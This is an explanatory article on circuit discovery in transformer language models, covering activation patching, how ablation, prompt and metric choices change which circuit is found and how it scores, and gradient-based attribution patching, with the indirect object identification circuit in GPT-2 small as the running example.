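# Circuit discovery in language models: how approximate methods return incorrect circuits, and how circuits are checked

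## Circuits, activation patching and what makes a circuit incorrect

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for one particular behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study circuits to work out the computations inside a trained model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. A whole language model is far too big to analyse this way, so researchers take one behaviour at a time, look for the parts that produce it, and then ask what each part contributes. The search for these parts is called circuit discovery. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe it in three steps: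 choosing a task, with a dataset and a metric for success; deciding what counts as a part; and intervening on the parts to see which ones change the metric.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately.

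Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vectors they receive. They add their outputs to them, and the running total is the residual stream. At any depth, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. They also show that the heads within a block work independently of one another, so that each head enters the total as a separate term. Leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the input of a component *v* is therefore

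$$\text{input}(v) = \text{embedding} + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \text{output}(u)$$

This sum lets researchers treat the model as a graph. A component is any unit they can intervene on, usually a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. An edge is one term of the sum, the connection by which one component's output enters a later component's input. Because the terms are separate, a researcher can change what component *u* contributes to component *v* without changing what *u* contributes to any other component. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and produces the behaviour in question.

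Circuit researchers still use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other model. It has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges between them. There are so many because every component connects to every later one, and because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what information it moves from them.

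### The indirect object identification task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has since been the field's standard example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The output measure, the number that tracks this behaviour, is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averages 3.56, and the model gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

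To find out which components matter, researchers pair each clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which changes the detail that the behaviour depends on. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts the IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". The sentence then no longer identifies John as the giver, so "John" and "Mary" become about equally likely completions. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference inside the model between the two prompts is due to that one name.

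Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They arrived at 26 heads, which together carry out a short procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. The heads fall into seven groups. (A head "attends" to a token when it draws information from that token's position.)

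| Group | Heads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to produce the duplication signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
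| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, and so lower the score of the right answer |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little until someone removes the name movers, then do the copying instead |

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, although they found that removing all MLP layers after the first destroys the behaviour.

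### Activation patching

The basic measurement in this work is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation (the values it outputs) with its activation on another prompt and measures the effect. It takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher stores every activation and notes the output measure.
2. In the corrupted run, the same happens with the corrupted prompt.
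3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites the chosen component's activation with the stored one from the other run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

The change in the output measure is the component's exact effect.

The patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, it is. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a pair of toy circuits to show that the two tests are not equivalent.

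Suppose a component C responds only if A *and* B both carry their clean values. Noising finds both A and B, because corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour. Denoising misses them, because restoring one in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Now suppose C responds if A *or* B carries its clean value. Noising misses both, because corrupting one has no effect while the other is still clean, but denoising finds them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the case in which the contributions of A and B add up, which either method detects, and proves that noising cannot recover a complete OR structure and that denoising cannot recover a complete AND structure. Most discovery methods rely on noising, so they can miss components that substitute for one another.

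In denoising, a component that restores the answer on its own may be only the last stage of a longer chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components: a head that carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron that combines the two words. The head is just as necessary as the neuron, but restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output.

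Each measurement requires a new run of the model, so researchers working on large models estimate the effects from gradients and judge the estimates against exact effects.

### What an exact effect leaves open

An effect is "exact" if it was measured by running the intervention, but an exact number doesn't necessarily capture a component's importance in every sense. The IOI circuit was the first clear example of this. The name mover heads write the answer in the intact model, but when Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Compensation is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing the original component still had a noticeable effect.

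Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a starker case in the same model, involving three edges that form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP layer, then to a head in the eleventh block, then to the output. Removing any one of the three left accuracy on IOI at 99.8% or more. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the names. Testing edges one at a time would therefore have missed all three, even without any approximation. Accuracy records only which name scored higher, so a single removal may have reduced the logit difference without changing accuracy. That is a reason to prefer a continuous measure, but the difference in accuracy between removing one edge and removing two is still large.

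The result also depends on what replaces the activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because their output is nearly constant across questions. The model relies on that constant output, and there is no sign that it carries information about any particular capital. This was a pilot with ten questions and a repeat on ten more, but both measurements were exact, and they support opposite conclusions about whether the neurons belong in a circuit for recalling capitals.

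### How a circuit can be incorrect

A circuit is most obviously incorrect when it fails to reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations to remove their information, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it closely reproduces the full model's behaviour under this test. The manual IOI circuit comes within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, achieving 87% of its performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness justifies studying the circuit in place of the model. Conclusions drawn from an unfaithful circuit may not apply to the model at all.

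A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it omits the other. A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour, including those that work against the right answer. To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of components from the circuit and from the whole model and check that the two still behave alike, repeating this for many different sets.

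The IOI results show why this needs a separate test. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit. Leaving out heads that push against the answer can offset leaving out heads that push towards it, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe as unsolved. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole group at a time, the naive circuit failed where the model still performed the task, while the fuller circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. But even the fuller circuit failed the hardest version of the test. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. This also makes automated discovery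 methods harder to judge, because manually found circuits were the ground truth that the first such methods were meant to recover. If a method's circuit differs from the manual IOI circuit, the method may be wrong, or it may have found something that the manual search missed.

The opposite error is to include parts that the model does not use. Minimality is the requirement that every part of the circuit be needed. Redundancy complicates this too, since a backup head appears unnecessary while the heads it backs up are present. Wang and colleagues therefore count a head as needed if removing it matters after *some* set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads pass, though a few have an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. Many studies skip this check and show only that their components are sufficient. In an example from Yavuz, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answers "Scar" when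 asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. If 12 selected neurons are given the activations they have when the question is only who the main character is, the answer becomes "Simba". Four of the 12 are enough to change the answer, so the effect of the whole group is not evidence that the other eight are necessary.

Finally, a circuit that passes these tests can still mislead if researchers present it as the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), tested every possible subnetwork, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but Chen and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 small by penalising their search for reusing edges it had already chosen. They found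 two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each 100% accurate when run with everything else set to zero. The two circuits share 96 edges, about 4% of their combined total.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a search finds several circuits for one task. Chen and colleagues believe that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that discovery algorithms draw different samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs that implement one computation. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and frequent tokens, but edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered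 at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, so neither settles the question for the other's case. Both groups agree that finding one good circuit does not show that it is the only one.

### What depends on getting it right

An explanation earns its keep partly by predicting things. Since the IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating *both* names should confuse the model. It did: the share of sentences on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. (They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.)

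Explanations may also come to matter legally. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic by which those systems work, and Mahale asks whether discovered circuits could serve as evidence. He ran circuit discovery for IOI on GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a usable circuit, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Two analysts who chose different but defensible settings would disagree about the location 57% of the time. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones, but the rate is still 27% among circuits of equal size. An auditor would be unlikely to accept either rate, though the study covers only one model and one task.

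For people who want to change a model, the kind of error in a circuit matters. Méloux and colleagues observe that uniqueness may be unimportant if the aim is prediction or control, because any of several valid circuits will do if intervening on it works. If a circuit omits the backups to the name movers, an edit that disables only the name movers leaves the behaviour almost intact, and a monitor that watches only the name movers misses the answer when it comes through the backups. If a circuit includes superfluous components, editing them may damage unrelated behaviours. A circuit that was correct when someone found it can also become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines this problem for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training on text, which changes the weights while the map of important components stays fixed.

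## Choosing the prompts, the output measure and the ablation

To find a circuit for a behaviour such as IOI, a researcher must first choose the prompts that represent the task, the output measure that tracks it, and the ablation, which is the method of switching off the rest of the model while testing one part. Different choices would lead to a different circuit or give the same circuit a very different score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested published circuits under other, equally reasonable settings. They concluded that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation and the output measure.

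### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Common options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers; heads and MLP layers; heads with separate query, key and value inputs; neurons | Heads |
| Part ablated | Whole components, single edges, or complete paths from input to output | Whole components |
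| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only some | Specific positions |
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run | Into a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it (its complement) | The complement |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two of them had made the same six choices.

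Ablating an edge affects only one later component, so it is more precise than ablating a whole component. Path ablation is more precise still, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A circuit made of edges is a stronger claim than one made of components because it specifies which connections carry the behaviour. A test that ablates only whole components leaves every connection between the circuit's components intact, including those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues measured how much this can inflate a circuit's accuracy. In their copying task, accuracy was 12% to 62% when only the edges common to all conditions stayed intact, and 51% to 99% when every outgoing edge of the same components stayed intact. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the gap was 85 percentage points.

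Direction and set together give four tests, each with its own criterion for success:

| Model runs on | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Corrupted values into the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted prompt | Clean values into the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean prompt | Corrupted values into everything else | The behaviour survives |
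| Corrupted prompt | Clean values into everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they are not equivalent. In the restored run, the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel along edges outside it. Corrupting those edges in the clean run prevents this.

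### The IOI circuit under other settings

The published score for the IOI circuit is 87% of the logit difference recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{logit difference with the complement ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

Wang and colleagues got this figure by replacing each head outside the circuit with its mean activation over prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

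Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. This was the most awkward result for the original study, which had specified its circuit as edges at particular token positions. Under the test that matches this specification, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. On balance, therefore, the edges outside the circuit weaken the full model's preference for the right name.

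Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the output favored the repeated name over the recipient's. Scores were consistently higher on prompts that mention the giver first than on prompts that mention the recipient first.

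None of this refutes the circuit, but the 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues suspect that a team using other settings would have trusted the circuit much less and might have included different edges.

### The output measure

Even with the ablation fixed, the score depends on whether one averages before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores, because prompts on which the model hardly distinguishes the names can dominate the average. Averaging the logit differences first gives those prompts little weight. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first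 gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

Either average hides large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, but these extreme scores probably come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero and matter little in themselves. The ordinary spread matters more, because scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well.

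Part of this variation comes from the model itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed the exact effects of GPT-2 small's edges separately for each input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs from the same task was often about half its mean.

The logit difference compares two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it does not show whether the circuit would produce a name at all. The probability of the right answer depends on every competing token. The KL divergence compares the full output distributions of the model and the circuit, which makes it attractive for testing. However, its gradient is zero when the two distributions are identical, so gradient estimates that start from that point are uninformative.

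### What zero, mean and resample ablation remove

Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces an activation with zeros. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Zeroing activations can push the model into states that never arise in normal operation, so a drop in performance may reflect general disruption.

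Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range than zero ablation does. They remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. In every IOI prompt the next word should be a name, so both methods preserve the information that a name is due. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides on a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given and the question is how the model picks the right name. The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged and how many. A mean over ordinary web text would no longer contain the information that a name is due, and the IOI score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts.

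Resample ablation differs from mean ablation in one important way. Its values come from a particular corrupted prompt, so they can push the model towards that prompt's answer. The effect is plain in a circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the entire model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resample ablation. (Nanda and colleagues were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact and never said that they had the full circuit, so this does not contradict them.)

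#### One edge, two correct answers

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so any disagreement between ablations could be due to a poor circuit. Miller and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using a tiny transformer whose weights were set without training. The program Tracr compiles a short piece of code directly into the weights, so every step of the computation is known in advance.

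The X-Proportion model outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. It has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first MLP layer and the second attention head. The MLP layer marks which characters are "x", and the head averages these marks over the positions up to the current one. The head needs position numbers to restrict the average to those positions, and it receives them along a direct edge from the input.

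Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. Under zero ablation, the position numbers disappear and the head can no longer take the right average. The edge belongs to the circuit.
2. Under resample ablation, the edge carries its value from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The third position is still the third position, so the information that the head uses is unchanged, and so is the output. The edge does not belong to the circuit.

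Both answers are exact. They differ because zero ablation makes working out the positions part of the task, while resample ablation takes the positions as given.

Conmy and colleagues misjudged three discovery algorithms because of this distinction. They tested the algorithms on X-Proportion and a second compiled model. One of the three was their own, ACDC, which ablates edges one by one and discards those that make little difference. They took the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth, but all three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to the edges needed under resample ablation, and adapted the two algorithms that had worked on whole components to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

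#### Larger models

In trained models, too, a circuit's score depends on the ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, score the manual IOI circuit at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation, where 1 matches the full model. Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits with resample ablation, under which the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy in the four larger models. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. Under zero ablation, it fell to near chance in the models with 410 million parameters or more. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports even sharper contrasts for circuits that complete Python function documentation. Circuits found with resample ablation scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored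 well under a different ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, as expected if the replacement values matter more when they are used in more of the model.

The replacement value also affects which circuit a search returns. Méloux and colleagues ran a gradient-based search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. With mean values, the search returned 28 edges. With values from corrupted prompts, it returned 16, all of them among the 28. With values from corrupted prompts and the scores combined by median instead of sum, it returned 10, only 3 of them among the 28. The three circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 19% to 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness doesn't favor any of them.

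### How the prompts shape the circuit

A circuit can contain only what the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts reveals. For IOI, some researchers change just the second "John", while others replace all the names. If only the second "John" changes, "Mary" is the same in both prompts, so an edge that merely carries the identity of "Mary" forward may have no measurable effect. Replacing all the names changes the information that edge carries, so it can enter the circuit. Seemingly irrelevant details can also change the result. Chen and colleagues got different IOI circuits from a fast gradient method by changing only which names appeared in the prompts, even though the method has no randomness of its own.

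Discovery methods usually score every edge on each clean prompt, average the scores over the dataset and return one circuit. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it clearly doesn't, using four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated pattern) and entity binding (reading that the medicine is in box D and the rose in box C, then saying what box D contains). For each pair of tasks, they searched for one circuit on 600 prompts from the first task, another on 600 from the second, and a third on a mixture of 300 from each. They kept the top 5% of edges and tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

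Their score subtracts a baseline:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches the fully ablated one, but scores can fall outside this range. The table gives some of the results for EAP-IG, a gradient-based method. Each cell shows the score on task A, then on task B.

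| Model | Tasks A / B | Circuit from A | Circuit from B | Circuit from mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI / sequence completion | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entity binding / sequence completion | 0.80, 0.26 | −0.02, 0.62 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition / entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition / IOI | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.15, 1.06 | 0.92, 0.84 |
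| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI / sequence completion | 1.06, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.78 |

A circuit from one task usually does badly on the other, while the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it covered two tasks, but comparing its edges with those of the single-task circuits shows this. In the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search had combined two circuits rather than found a general mechanism that serves both tasks.

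The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a dataset with 30% IOI prompts scored 88% as well on IOI as one found on IOI alone, and at 40% the two scored the same. Rai and colleagues also repeated the experiment for this pair of tasks with exact edge ablations. The mixed circuit again worked on both tasks (0.84 and 0.46), so the gradient approximation doesn't explain the result. Mixed circuits don't always work on both tasks, though. With EAP, a simpler gradient method, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

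#### Variants of a single task

A single task, as researchers define it, may already contain several mechanisms, which is a more realistic worry than mixing addition with entity binding by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the number of people, the word order or the kind of label while keeping the task the same. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another, and counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

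Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that require the eighth. Four of the seven complete failures were in IOI, where one of the changes was from first names to labels such as "Person X". Only the seven complete failures are good evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure may just mean that the harder variant requires everything the easier one does and more.

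One comparison, in which the boxes had colours instead of letters, had to be dropped because Qwen's logit difference with everything ablated was almost the same as the full model's. The denominator of the score was therefore close to zero, and resampling the test prompts moved the score by about 122 percentage points. The choice of corrupted prompts matters here because it affects the gap between the two logit differences, and when that gap is this small, the score can't establish whether a circuit passes or fails.

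To address this, the researchers group the prompts before the search. For each prompt, they record which edges have large estimated effects. They cluster prompts with similar records, then search for a circuit in each cluster. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed IOI with sequence completion, this produced seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. Clustering also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. But only four of those pairs produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants, and random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering also relies on the estimated effects being right, so it is best used to suggest groups that further tests can confirm.

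### What is lost when token positions are merged

A head may do one thing at the second "John" and another at the end of the sentence. Most automated methods sum an edge's scores over all token positions, then keep or drop the edge at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors this causes.

When an edge's scores are summed across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another has a sum of 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3, and the search drops it despite its large effect. The sum can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions ranks above one that scores 2 and 0.

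Haklay and colleagues tested how common this is by ranking GPT-2 small's edges on IOI with and without cancellation between positions. Among the top 1% of edges, the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for rankings that used the same method on different subsets of the data. Their test for the second error gave almost the same result, 17.5% compared with 3.6%.

Their method scores every edge separately at each position. It also adds edges that connect positions, since attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. On Greater-Than, its circuits were about as faithful as merged circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Some of that difference comes from how edges are counted, because a merged circuit has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. The advantage also held on IOI, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender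 bias. For these comparisons, the researchers counted how often the circuit and the full model produced the same next token, a measure they consider closer to the model's behaviour than a ratio of logit differences.

Treating token positions separately is difficult across prompts because the fifth token of one may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. A schema addresses this by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, so that "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although they differ in length. Language models can write these schemas. For Greater-Than, a human-designed schema separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. A language model working from the text alone put all four in one span, and the smaller circuits found with its schema were less faithful. When the researchers also gave it the tokens that most influenced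 the model under study, it separated the digits as the human had, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the human schema. All prompts must contain the spans in the same order, so the approach does not extend to freely varying text.

### What to write down before the search

The number of defensible settings is large enough that a researcher who tries several and reports the best score can make almost any circuit look good. Mahale's thousands of IOI runs give an idea of how much room there is. The protection is to fix the following in advance:

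- **Prompts:** the templates, the variants and their proportions, whether prompts that the model gets wrong are included, and a separate set for testing.
- **Corrupted prompts:** what changes, what stays the same, and how far the output measure moves between the two.
- **Output measure:** the full formula, with any baseline and the order of averaging.
- **Ablation:** all six choices, and for mean ablation the prompts in the average and their number.
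- **Combining scores:** how the search pools scores across prompts and token positions.

Some of these choices follow from the claim about the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit specified as edges needs a test that ablates edges, and one specified at certain token positions needs a test at those positions. The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation depends on what the researcher counts as part of the task, so the plan should state this scope in words ("how the model chooses between two names, given that a name comes next"). The search and the main test should use the same ablation, and repeating the test with a different ablation shows how much the result depends on that choice.

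Méloux and colleagues also recommend measuring stability by repeating the search on at least 100 resampled versions of the dataset and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if pairs of these circuits share, on average, more than 80% of their combined edges. In their experiments with three models and three tasks, the average was 56%. Circuits with low overlap can still behave similarly, as the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues showed, but researchers should not attach much importance to any particular edge based on a single search.

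## Estimating the effect of every component from gradients

After choosing the prompts, the output measure and the ablation, a researcher scores the edges. Activation patching gives exact scores but needs a separate run for each edge on each prompt pair. With 100 prompt pairs, the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small require about 3.2 million patched runs. At 100 runs a second, that takes nine hours for one task in a small model from 2019. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, judged that this would take too much compute and ran the exact method only on a smaller model. Hanna and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small a year later, but not on GPT-2 XL or Pythia-2.8B.

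Exact scoring takes many more runs when the units are smaller. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Scoring them all exactly would take 2.7 billion runs for one prompt pair.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It needs three passes through the model for each prompt pair, however many components there are.

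### From an exact effect to a slope

Take one component, with activation *a* on the clean prompt and *a′* on the corrupted prompt. Treat the output measure *L* as a function of this activation alone: the prompt stays clean, and everything downstream of the component recomputes. The exact effect of patching in the corrupted activation is

$$\text{exact effect} = L(a') - L(a)$$

Near a known point, a smooth function is roughly equal to its value at that point plus its slope times the distance moved. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

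$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Subtracting *L(a)* from both sides leaves the attribution patching estimate:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* contains one slope for each number in the activation, measured in the clean run. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.2) on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the slopes are 0.8 and −0.5. The first number falls by 1.5, which should change the output measure by −1.2. The second rises by 0.2, which should change it by −0.1. The estimated effect is the sum, −1.3. The estimate would be exact if *L* changed linearly between the two activations.

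The slopes come from a backward pass, the procedure that developers use to train networks. It works back from the output by the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Along the way it also computes the slope for every activation, and attribution patching uses these. The whole procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store every activation, as in activation patching.
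2. Run a backward pass from the output measure on the clean prompt and store the gradient at every activation.
3. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply by the gradient and add up the results.

The last step does not run the model at all. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* it takes a single line of code.

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the three passes together take about as much as four forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as the estimate. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

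Because the estimate is linear, the score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores can be added this way only for parts that do not feed into one another. For example, the scores of a head in one layer and a head in the next do not add up to the effect of patching both, because the second head's activation depends on the first's.

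The sign of a score predicts whether corrupting the component will raise or lower *L*. If *L* is the logit difference, a negative score means that corrupting the component should weaken the preference for the right answer. When Syed and colleagues scored the edges of the IOI circuit, those leaving name mover heads had mostly negative scores, and those leaving negative name movers had mostly positive ones. Some papers define *L* as a loss, which reverses the signs. A component can also help on some prompts and hurt on others, so its average score across prompts may be near zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, which discards the sign.

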